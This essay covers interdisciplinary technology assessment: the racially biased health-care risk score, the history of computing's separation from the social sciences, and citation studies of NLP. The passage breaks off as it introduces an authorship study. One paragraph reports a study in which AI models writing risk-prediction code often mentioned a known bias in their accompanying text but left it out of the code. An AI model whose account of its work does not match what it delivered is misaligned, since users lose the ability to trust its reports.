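# Computer science, the social sciences and the humanities in technology assessment: what hinders joint work and what helps it

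## What is technology assessment, and why does it need more than one field?

Technology assessment is the systematic study of how a technology affects society, or is likely to affect it. The technology may be a power station, a gene-editing method or a piece of software. Unintended effects matter as much as planned ones. The results go to people who must make decisions about the technology, such as a parliament drafting a law or a firm still designing a product.

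*Assessing technological innovations* (Heyen, Friedewald and colleagues, 2022) traces technology assessment to the 1960s, when pollution and pesticides had shaken the belief that technical progress and social progress were the same thing. The United States Congress created the first institution for it, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. The practice has since branched. *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026) discusses how Armin Grunwald, who heads Germany's largest institute for the subject, divides it into advice to policymakers, dialogue with the public and work within engineering. The branches share methods, and a project may belong to more than one.

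### The main forms

The oldest form of technology assessment is the expert study for a parliament. Legislators choose a topic, and analysts gather the relevant scientific knowledge and write a report. Germany's parliamentary office has worked this way since 1990, with the Bundestag setting the agenda and the analysts working independently. Grunwald stresses that the analysts present options with the likely consequences of each, whereas an academy of science would often recommend one course.

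Such studies have limits that a broad team does not remove. In the 1980s a large group from several fields spent more than two years assessing three uses of solar energy, and its members recorded their doubts as they worked. In the tally that Heyen and colleagues reproduce, 47 of the 137 notes concerned missing data, methods or knowledge, and 45 concerned time and money. Only two concerned disagreement within the team, though the notes were the team's own assessment of its work.

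Participatory assessment brings in citizens and organised interests, on the reasoning that a new technology raises questions of value on which experts have no special authority. Denmark's parliament founded a Board of Technology in 1985, amid controversy over two Danish companies' plans to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria. The board became known for the consensus conference, at which a panel of lay people questions experts and then writes a joint statement. The usual objection is that little happens afterwards. A study for the European Commission of participatory projects in several countries found that those in Germany had very little effect on policy or public debate. Many members of the Bundestag also saw citizen panels as a challenge to the authority of elected representatives.

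Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch and Danish researchers developed in the 1980s, aims to let affected groups influence a technology while designers can still change it. Grunwald suspects that assessment within engineering would be the largest branch of technology assessment if it included every life-cycle analysis of a product's environmental burden, but concedes that nobody can draw a sharp line between such assessment and ordinary engineering.

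All these forms need knowledge that no single university department holds. Grunwald argued in 1999 that the ethics of technology has too little contact with facts and policy to guide a decision on its own, and that assessment without ethics tends to pass for neutral and so leaves its value judgments undefended. Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) go further in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, arguing that research institutions should treat the social sciences and humanities, the fields that study people, institutions, history, culture and values, as part of what makes technical research good. They object that scholars from these fields are usually brought in late, to manage the ethical implications of decisions already taken. Their evidence consists of historical examples, such as the public mistrust that followed nuclear power, which make the claim plausible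 but do not test it.

### How fields combine

A discipline has its own methods and its own idea of good research, and it usually has departments, journals and degrees to pass them on. The essay *Interdisciplinarity* starts from this definition and distinguishes several ways to bring disciplines together. In multidisciplinary work, fields study the same subject side by side. A government concerned about poverty might ask economists to model how many households are poor and education researchers how schools can help the children. Both answers are useful, but neither changes the other. In interdisciplinary work, fields combine their concepts or methods to answer a shared question. For example, computer scientists and linguists might work together to trace how language changes across a very large collection of texts.

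Integration is the step that combines findings from different fields into one analysis instead of separate chapters. One example in the essay is a doctoral study of how researchers find data to reuse. Its author combined information science with science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another, to produce a single account of who the users are and what they do.

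Much collaboration is less equal than that. In a service role, one field supplies an input to another and has no say in the questions. For example, a historian might explain how city boundaries moved so that a colleague can merge old census files. This work is fine in itself, but it is not enough when an assessment also needs the historian's doubts about the question.

### A worked example: the health-care risk score

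Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) show what integration can change in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of an American hospital. They examined a commercial program that health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a scheme that gives people with complicated illnesses extra nursing time and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this class scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers came from medicine, health policy and economics. They had the program's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the scheme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted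 the patient's doctor to consider it.

Someone who read only the code and its accuracy statistics would have found little wrong. The program took in a year of insurance claims, with age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, and left race out. From these it predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year. One common test for bias in such a score is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their group. With R for the score and Y for the outcome:

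E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

With cost as Y, the equation nearly held. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The program also complied with privacy law and broke no regulator's rule, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

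When Y was health, the equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients were also in worse health on measures of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia.

The arithmetic of the two tests is identical. Thinking to run the second requires doubting that a dollar of spending stands for the same amount of illness in every patient, and that doubt comes from research on access to care. Every patient in the study had insurance, but distance, transport, jobs and child care still keep poorer people away from the doctor. Many studies have also found lower trust in the health system among Black patients and biased perceptions among physicians. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, the patients accepted more preventive care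 from the Black doctors. The hospital's own records also showed a difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, with less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate illness among Black patients, and a more accurate one would not have helped. Social scientists call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it stands for.

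Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
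| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row. But as the middle column shows, the original target, cost, would have worked better for a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. Cost was a defensible choice, since the scheme existed partly to save money, and the paper calls it reasonable. The right target depends on what the scheme is for, which can't be determined from accuracy statistics.

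A larger figure from the same paper is quoted more often: the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This rise comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients of each race were equally ill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* wrongly attributes it to the change of target. Doctors corrected little of the imbalance. Of the patients who actually entered the scheme, 19.2 per cent were Black, against 18.3 per cent if patients had been drawn at random at each score level.

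After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients of its own and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's data and training procedure but had it predict an index combining cost and health instead of cost alone. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The replication extends the finding beyond that centre, but it still covers only one algorithm.

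### What followed

Within days of publication, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the program, to stop using it or show that there was no problem. The company defended its product, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Routine checks later incorporated the finding. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether a model's target is a fair stand-in for patients' needs. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before release, is stricter. Evaluators must find a measure of clinical need that does not derive from the training target, and if they have none, their equity result counts as information only.

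American law also changed. A 2024 federal rule, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans discrimination through such tools and requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The Optum program left out race but used age and sex, so, as the rule is worded, the duty would have covered it. But the duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the racial bias in this program came from its target. In June 2026 HHS, the federal health department, said it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination after a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity.

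Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) also went back to the data, which had been released as a synthetic copy. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, they trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic details. Whatever the size of the scheme, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also enrolled more Black patients.

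That result contradicts the usual advice to give a model all the data available, and the authors prove when to expect it. Roughly, an extra input does harm if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the recorded stand-in for the outcome but falls with the true outcome. Their plainest example is policing. If two people have identical arrest records and one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to a model therefore improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast of crime.

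A modeller usually cannot tell from the data whether a given input behaves like this, because nobody recorded the true outcome. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, add that many different causal stories can produce the same data set, so the modeller needs experiments or outside knowledge to choose between them. They recommend close work with law, the social sciences and the humanities.

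### Where engineers can manage alone

Engineers find and repair many faults without help from other fields, which is the best reason to doubt that every assessment needs more than one field. Grunwald notes that engineers have always had to think about malfunctions and liability, and for that reason counts them as predecessors of technology assessment. Suppose the Optum program had lost a tenth of the claims records while loading them. A programmer who compared the files with the loaded table would catch the error without needing a sociologist's help.

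The same doubt applies to the health-care case. The repair changed one variable. The central fact, that the health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, had been in print for at least two decades, so a statistician who had read the right literature could have acted on it without a joint project. The project needed knowledge from other fields, but not necessarily people from those fields.

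In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the statisticians Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write risk-prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. In each task, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. For example, patients who received extra care look healthier in the records because the care worked, so a model trained on everyone's records will underestimate how ill such patients would be without it. Under certain assumptions, training only on people who did not get the extra care corrects this exactly. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 per cent of the answers applied this correction. The five newest models nearly always got it right when given only a plain description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes.

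Without any hint, those five models applied the remedy in 78 per cent of answers on employment, 23 per cent on child welfare and 2 per cent on health care. In 40 per cent of the health-care answers, the accompanying text mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Zhang and Coston chose this fault because it has a concrete technical fix. They left stand-in outcomes, such as cost in place of medical need, to further study.

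## How did computer science come to stand apart from the study of society?

Programmers like those who built the health-care score have little reason to read research on access to medical care. Computing and the study of society developed in different departments, mostly as a side effect of other concerns. In the 1960s and 1970s, the founders of computer science needed universities to accept it as a subject, and they argued over whether it was a branch of mathematics, a kind of engineering or a science of its own. None of these definitions covered the effects of computers on the people around them.

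### Mathematics, engineering or science

Universities resisted the new subject at first. Tedre and Denning (2017), in *Shifting Identities in Computing*, describe academic pioneers who worked in other people's departments without their own students, budgets or posts. Their basic ideas had come from mathematicians, logicians and electrical engineers, so they had to show that computing shared much with those fields but could not be reduced to any of them. They also had to show that it was more than a technology, because technology departments had low standing. Each university put its computer scientists in whichever existing school would take them. Purdue opened the first computer science department in 1962 inside its division of mathematical sciences, while hardware specialists elsewhere stayed in electrical engineering.

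The three answers lead to different ways of judging a program. Third Bit's *Four Traditions Revisited* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Matti Tedre and Erkki Sutinen. A mathematician treats a program as an abstract object that is correct or incorrect. An engineer treats it as something that acts on the world and asks how effective and reliable it is. A scientist uses it to model an information process and asks how accurate the model is. The health-care score would have done well on all three tests. Engineers come closest to questioning the score's target, but they usually take the objective from whoever commissioned the system.

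One early definition of computer science was wide enough to include society. In *Computer Science*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Newell, Perlis and Simon (1967) argued that "phenomena breed sciences", so the existence of computers meant there must be a science of computers and the phenomena surrounding them. On any ordinary reading, those phenomena include an office reorganising itself around a new payroll system. Herbert Simon, who had a doctorate in political science and later won a Nobel Prize in economics, was well placed to see this. But the definition won over few people in other departments, many of whom held that only nature could be the object of a science. When Newell and Simon returned to it in their lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, they focused on the machine itself. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) calls the programmed machine "the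 organism we study". Newell and Simon said that people build computers to serve society, but that a basic scientist builds them to discover new phenomena.

By then it had become more common to define computer science more narrowly, as the study of algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs carry out. Because algorithms are mathematical objects, this definition gave the subject a respectable core. But Tedre and Denning note that it left out much of computing, including operating systems, databases and artificial intelligence.

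By contrast, Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted more engineering and less pure mathematics in computer science. He argued in *One Man's View of Computer Science* (1969) that this was partly because departments would need a lot of money and society pays more readily for practical results. He also wanted computer scientists to leave applications to the departments concerned, so that business schools, for example, would teach the business uses of computers. This division of labour was sensible when there were few staff, but it removed the systems people used from computing courses. As a remedy, Hamming proposed requiring every student to take a strong minor in a field other than computing or mathematics.

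In the same lecture, Hamming said that ethics, professional behaviour and social responsibility must enter the curriculum. He said that programmers had less regard than accountants for professional standards: they cared little about the confidentiality of personal records, and most believed they could take any program with them when they changed employer. He doubted that a separate course would help, and thought that students would learn these things only from how their professors behaved in every course.

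Historians disagree about why abstraction won, and have often attributed it to a search for prestige. *Infrastructure to Abstraction*, a paper on the programme of a historians' meeting in Edinburgh in July 2026, offers an economic explanation. Hardware was expensive and firms such as IBM controlled its development, so universities turned to modelling and planning, which needed less equipment. *Computing and the University*, on the same programme, compares Stanford, Wellesley and Clemson and finds that the people who brought computing into universities were motivated by ethics and emotional attachment as well as by a wish for money and influence. Both papers draw on the archives of a few American institutions. Neither gives hostility to the social sciences as a motive, which suggests that the separation was largely a by-product.

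In 1989 a joint committee of the two main professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, settled the dispute by describing computing as a blend of theory, abstraction and design, which corresponded to the three traditions of mathematics, science and engineering. Its chair, Peter Denning, later co-wrote the history quoted here. Computing curricula added social subjects later, as the internet and the web spread.

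### Objections from inside the field

Some computer scientists had been objecting since the Vietnam War. According to Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests by technology workers, a group called Computer People for Peace pressed the ACM to take an anti-war position, and its New York members collected 320 signatures against military uses of technology. By 1970 the group had branches in four cities. Dove (1970), in *Computer Professionals for Peace*, listed racism, male chauvinism and the "mystification of computers" among the group's concerns.

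The ACM's leaders disagreed over such matters. In a recollection that the ACM (2022) published for its 75th anniversary, Denning describes one camp, led by Jean Sammet, that wanted a strictly scientific society and another, led by Herb Grosch, that wanted it to campaign on human rights. Denning, president from 1980 to 1982, took a middle course. He thought the ACM should speak on public policy only when its members' expertise gave them something valuable to say. The papers that followed dealt with subjects that computer scientists could address without help from sociologists: the loss of university staff to industry, standards for experimental research, cryptography and a computer network for academics.

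Joseph Weizenbaum made a broader objection. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was alarmed to see people confide in it. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that people should not hand tasks that call for human judgement and wisdom to computers, even if computers could perform them. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. McCarthy asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, which is a question about capability. Weizenbaum's claim was about what people owe one another, so no demonstration of a capable program could refute it.

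Rob Kling, who trained in artificial intelligence, joined the computer science department at the University of California, Irvine, where he and his colleagues collected evidence on how American local governments used computers. *Computers and Politics* (1982), which came out of that work, found that computing tended to reinforce the power of the officials who already controlled an organisation, contrary to predictions that it would make government more open or hand control to technicians. The researchers could not have learned this from the software and had to study the organisations using it. Kling later moved to a school of library and information science, and much American research of this kind came to be done in such schools.

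Two other efforts were institutions. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began among researchers in Palo Alto in 1981, became known for opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Its members argued that nobody should rely on the software because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. The group based its political argument on technical knowledge, as Denning had wanted, but it worked outside the ACM. It dissolved in 2013.

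Several West German universities created professorships in *Informatik und Gesellschaft* ("computing and society"). These professors belonged to computing faculties and could vote on degrees and appointments, which a visiting lecturer in ethics cannot do. The weakness is that the rest of the faculty can leave the subject to one professor.

### Philip Agre's attempt to reform AI

The fullest account of why such efforts stalled comes from Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls colleagues who described philosophy as a failed project and the social sciences as sterile. They judged ideas by whether they could be formalised, meaning restated so exactly that a program could carry them out. Agre had learned to judge ideas the same way, and he could not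 read other fields beyond a popular level because every text looked to him like an imprecise description of a mechanism.

Agre's main example is the word "planning". In a program, a plan is a specific data structure, a list of steps that the machine builds and then follows. In conversation, the same researchers applied the word to any orderly behaviour. A critic who said that people do not get through the day by making and following plans therefore seemed to be saying that human behaviour has no order, which is absurd. Because the word had both a precise and a loose meaning, researchers could reinterpret any objection in this way.

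Colleagues told dissenters to build something better, and Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, tried. Agre had filled notebooks with incidents from daily life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal during washing-up, and had concluded that people mostly improvise in familiar surroundings. Chapman's program Pengi, on which Agre also worked, played a video game by improvising from moment to moment.

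Pengi worked, but it did not settle the argument. It viewed the game from above, as if from infinitely far away, a habit Agre wanted the field to give up. Anyone who liked the old vocabulary could still describe the program as having knowledge and executing plans. The paper on Pengi attracted many citations, but Agre attributed this partly to the American military's new interest in autonomous battlefield robots. Agre gave up on a clean break and recommended a slower practice in which researchers treat technical failures as clues to mistaken assumptions.

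Agre's essay is one person's memory of one laboratory, in a period when most AI programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and Agre warns readers about the limits of a personal narrative. The essay also contains evidence against a simple story of suppression. A foundation that supported military research paid for Agre's first five years as a graduate student, and the laboratory tolerated long stretches of reading in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes lived experience. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, judges that nobody can build such philosophy into a program without losing what matters in it, and sees Agre's lasting contribution as pushing technical people to examine their own history and assumptions. Malik and Malik (2021), in *Critical Technical Awakenings*, discuss other computer scientists who describe "waking up" from a narrow technical outlook.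 Agre was therefore not alone, but these accounts leave out people who never changed their minds, since they have no reason to write one.

### Two attempts at repair in the 1990s

By the 1990s the objectors had enough research behind them to ask for a place in the ordinary computing degree. ImpactCS, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, set out to define what every computing student should know about social and ethical issues. Its first report, *Consequences of Computing*, argues that knowledge of these issues was mature enough to support a standard. It credits sociologists with studies of computers at work and in education, anthropologists with close observation of people doing their jobs, and philosophers with work on privacy and professional duty. The framework combined each ethical topic with several levels of social analysis, from the individual to the whole world,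 so a class on privacy would have to consider what a database means for an organisation or a country as well as for one user.

The project's aims were partly met. The model curriculum that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society issued in 2001 devoted 16 of its 280 core hours to a compulsory area called "social and professional issues". It is hard to say how much of this was due to ImpactCS, since earlier curricula had already made some room for the subject. A block of 16 hours also resembles the separate course that Hamming had predicted would fail.

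The other attempt concerned research. The National Research Council's *Fostering Research on the Economic and Social Impacts of Information Technology* (1998) grew out of a June 1997 workshop. It found "relatively little interdisciplinary research" and too little conversation between technologists and social scientists. Sociologists seldom worked with economists, and even less often with computer scientists. The workshop's committee gave the internet as an example of the missed opportunities. It was producing new records of human behaviour, but few social scientists had the technical skill to turn them into usable data, and computer scientists could have worked with them to build the tools.

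Participants suggested joint workshops, courses and fellowships. They also pointed to the Human Genome Project, whose funders set aside about 3 to 5 per cent of the research budget for ethical, legal and social questions. One large computer company put social science at about 1 per cent of its research and development spending, while managers at two others estimated 10 per cent. These figures gave no clear benchmark because the companies had counted in different ways.

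Computer scientists had already shown that they would work across disciplines on suitable terms. Tedre and Denning recount that in the 1980s, those who joined physicists on large simulation projects found that their partners saw them mainly as programmers, there to provide a service. Relations improved after the National Science Foundation offered money for such projects on condition that computer scientists belonged to cross-disciplinary teams. After the 1998 report, the foundation included social and economic questions in a large new programme of information technology research, which began in 2000, but American computing research did not get a standing set-aside like the genome project's.

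### Does computing belong within the social sciences?

Twenty years later, the computing professor Randy Connolly concluded that adding ethics lessons would never be enough. In *Why Computing Belongs Within the Social Sciences* (2020), he compares Mark Zuckerberg's apology to Congress in 2018 with that of Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, after the financial crash of 2008. Greenspan admitted that a whole view of the world had been mistaken. Connolly thinks that computing departments teach a mistaken view too, that computational methods give a privileged insight into any subject.

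On this account, computer scientists developed this attitude as their field expanded. In the 1970s and 1980s they had to establish the field, and confidence helped them do it. They carried that confidence into the humanities and the study of society, where computational researchers made claims about social life without knowing much social theory. Connolly says sociologists were constantly told to adopt computational methods, while computer scientists were rarely told to learn sociology. Connolly calls the result a "quasi-colonizing mentality" and partly blames it for the industry's troubles with the public.

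Agre had already called computing "a kind of imperialism", but for a different reason. To build a system for a hospital, a designer first models what the hospital does, and the hospital must then work with that model. Even modest, well-read designers would do this. Wider reading can correct arrogance, but because designers have the power to describe other people's work for them, those people should have a say in the design.

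Connolly's evidence for this claim is weak. It consists largely of quotations from other commentators and examples in which social science might have helped. One example is the early internet, whose designers provided little security because, Connolly says, they were naive about human motives. But they were connecting a small number of research sites, so it was reasonable to assume that colleagues could be trusted. Citation counts can test whether ideas flow one way.

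There is also an argument that computer science was not so separate. Tedre and Denning cite a 2004 analysis by Paul Rosenbloom, who found that computing and virtually every other field influence each other. Newell and Simon received the Turing Award for their theories of human problem-solving as well as their programs. Formal grammars from linguistics helped to shape programming languages, and game theory from economics became part of the design of online auctions. Agre's experience suggests a limit to this argument. The psychology and philosophy that AI researchers could easily read had already adopted a style like their own, so they found their own ideas in it. Computing readily took in formal ideas from other fields but had more trouble with interpretation and history.

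Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, fits Connolly's argument less easily. It became an organised part of the ACM in 1982 and drew in psychologists, designers and anthropologists. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people struggling with a photocopier and showed in a 1987 book that they did not follow plans the way the machine's designers had assumed. Agre sought her out as one of the people who could explain what was wrong with AI. Interpretive social science thus entered computing and changed how some people designed systems, without anyone leaving the field. However, the same 2001 curriculum gave human-computer interaction only 8 core hours, half as many as social and professional issues.

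Social scientists also came late to computing, so a computer scientist looking for their help in 1970 would have found very little. *Consequences of Computing* dates the first sociological inquiry to the late 1970s, some thirty years after the first electronic computers, and the early classics it names are by technical people, Weizenbaum and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. There is now a subfield for this work, which McGill University's *What is the Social Studies of Computing?* places within science and technology studies and describes as the use of social science and humanities methods to understand computing as a human activity.

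Connolly's title is also open to objection. Connolly reasons that computing is a social science because it is bound up with power, but road-building and medicine are also bound up with power and are not social sciences. A field is a social science if its members study people, with methods suited to people, which some computer scientists do and many do not. Connolly's proposals do not depend on the title. They call for a change of outlook, with some social science courses in place of computing ones and some social scientists on the staff, and Connolly disclaims any wish to move departments.

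### The turn to "tech ethics"

Connolly was writing during a revival of concern about computing's effects on society. After 2016 the public learned that false stories had spread widely on social media during that year's American presidential election, that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and that a risk score used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at twice the rate of White ones. Companies, universities and governments responded with "tech ethics", meaning ethical principles, ethics teams and courses for people who build technology.

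Ben Green (2021), in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, documents how fast technology ethics grew. Of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A crowdsourced list of technology ethics courses passed 300 entries. Two academic conferences on fairness and ethics in computing first met in February 2018. Green observes that scholars of technology and society had made many of the same points for years before technologists recognised or rediscovered them.

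Green's main complaint is that tech ethics narrowed the subject to the choices of individual engineers. If harm comes from designers who lack training in ethics, then the remedy is training and checklists, and people debate how to build a system well rather than whether to build it at all and who should decide. Yet engineers seldom have much power over a company's strategy. Managers can keep staff from seeing what a project is for, and engineers who protest often resign or lose their place on the project. Green credits the most notable improvements to joint pressure from activists, employees, journalists and scholars.

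Ethical argument has had mixed results at Google. The company withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, because many employees jointly objected on ethical grounds. It then published AI principles, but several years later it was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts. It also forced out the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models.

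Critics call such conduct "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism and delay regulation. Green's most direct testimony comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where only 4 of the 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger was responsible for drafting "red lines" that no AI system should cross, but industry representatives had them removed. The wider claim that ethics programmes prevent binding rules is harder to establish from cases like this, and the European Union went on to ban some uses of AI in its AI Act of 2024.

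The critics also disagree about what they are criticising. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, accused technology companies of promoting "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions and of steering academic research to the same end. Some readers objected that this dismissed the many scholars and activists who used the label while exposing harm. Others, including Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin, well-known scholars of race and technology, sided with Ochigame or said that they had never called their own work "ethical AI". Elettra Bietti, in the same special issue as Green, seeks a position between ethics-washing and "ethics-bashing", the habit of dismissing moral philosophy because companies have misused its name. Salomé Viljoen cautions those who would rather rely on law, arguing that it helped to cause the industry's ethical crises.

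## How much do computer scientists cite and work with other fields?

Connolly criticized computing for sending its methods into other fields and taking little back. Reference lists are one way to check this, since researchers normally cite the work they use from other fields. The largest check covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language and that produced today's chatbots. NLP researchers should be well placed to borrow from other fields, because linguists, psychologists and sociologists also study language.

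### Citations in language processing

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, collected 76,745 papers from the field's main archive, along with the 3.1 million citations these papers make and the 1.8 million they receive. An automatic classifier, which is right about 86 per cent of the time, assigned each paper to one or more of 23 fields based on its title and abstract.

Computer science received 81.8 per cent of the citations in NLP papers, linguistics 7.6 per cent, mathematics 2.8, psychology 2.6 and sociology 1.0. Computer science's share rose from about 54 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2020.

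Citations to NLP papers are almost as concentrated, with 79.4 per cent coming from computer science, so in this branch of computing, at least, neither side cites the other much. NLP papers cited other fields about 570,000 times and other fields cited NLP about 380,000 times, so NLP does not appear to influence other fields while ignoring their work. The difference between the two totals means little, because all 23 fields in the database make more citations than they receive.

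To express the variety of a reference list as one number, Wahle and colleagues defined the Citation Field Diversity Index (CFDI):

CFDI = 1 − Σ p_f²

Here p_f is the share of citations that go to field f, and the sum runs over all fields. The index is the chance that two citations drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, go to different fields. Suppose an NLP paper has ten references: five to computer science, three to linguistics, one to psychology and one to sociology. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.36, so the index is 0.64. A paper with eight references to computer science, one to linguistics and one to mathematics scores 0.34. A paper that cites only one field scores 0, and one that spreads its references evenly over 23 fields scores the maximum, 0.96.

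Wahle and colleagues report in their abstract that the index for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, however, they give 0.31 as the end point for incoming citations and say that the index for outgoing citations fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, which would leave it at about 0.4. The lower figure fits the rest of their data better, because if 83 per cent of citations go to one field, the index cannot exceed 1 − 0.83², which is 0.31. The fall is large on either figure, while the average for all fields rose by 0.08 over the same four decades.

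The index does not measure which fields a paper cites. Replacing the sociology reference in the invented list with one to mathematics would leave the score at 0.64. Between 2000 and 2020, linguistics fell from 60.3 to 26.9 per cent of NLP's citations outside computer science, and mathematics gained most of what linguistics lost, probably because neural networks need a lot of mathematics. A reader interested in the social sciences and humanities therefore also needs to look at each field's share.

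One explanation for the fall is that NLP now has a larger literature of its own to cite. In 1980 only 5 per cent of NLP's citations went to other NLP papers, since there were few of them. By 2020 the figure was 40 per cent, and by 2022 it equalled the average across all fields. Researchers may also draw on older linguistics indirectly, by citing recent NLP papers that cite it.

But growth does not explain where the remaining citations go. The share of NLP papers' citations that goes to computer science is 73.9 percentage points higher than the average field's, and the share that goes to psychology is 5 points lower. Before 2000, the most cited NLP papers tended to cite a wider range of fields than other NLP papers did, but in the 2010s they cited a narrower range. New researchers learn from these papers what a reference list should look like.

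A follow-up study, *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), found that the work cited in NLP papers was 9.4 years old on average, the lowest figure among the 20 fields and two branches of computing compared. NLP papers mostly cite computer science papers that are four to ten years old, but their citations to other fields more often go to papers that are ten to twenty years old. The linguistics work they cite is about 13 years old on average. This could mean that NLP researchers respect the classics of linguistics or that they have stopped following current work in the field, and the ages alone are not enough to tell which.

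### The rest of artificial intelligence

The fall in NLP does not appear in a broader comparison. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They divided them into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, NLP, and web search. Their measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

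H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of citations in discipline k. Like the CFDI, it is zero when every citation falls in one discipline, and it rises as the spread becomes wider and more even. For the works that papers draw on, machine learning scored about 1.9 and the other four branches about 1.5. Li and colleagues found these levels largely unchanged over 25 years, although their abstract speaks of a growing reliance on outside disciplines.

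The two studies differ in ways that could explain their disagreement. Li and colleagues scored each paper separately, whereas the 81.8 per cent and similar shares for NLP are calculated from all the field's citations combined. Li and colleagues had only 7,280 NLP papers, from three conferences, and their data begin in 2000. They also used much finer categories. Information systems, for example, counts as a separate discipline, so a paper can score well for variety while citing only fields close to computing. Some of the labels also look doubtful. Computational mechanics, a branch of engineering, appears as a main source for research on web search.

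Their breakdown of sources is more informative than the score. About 30 per cent of the citations in machine learning are to statistics and statistical physics, and over 40 per cent of those in computer vision are to engineering subjects. Only NLP draws mainly on fields that study people, namely linguistics, psychology and cognitive neuroscience. In most of AI, then, a varied reference list probably contains a lot of engineering and statistics.

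These counts give every citation the same weight. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-care score because they knew the research on access to care. That research shaped the whole study, but a database counts each of the few citations to it the same as a passing mention in an introduction.

### Who writes about society?

Working with other fields, unlike citing them, shows in a paper's list of authors. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) examined 101,919 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2014 to 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, language, and computers and society.

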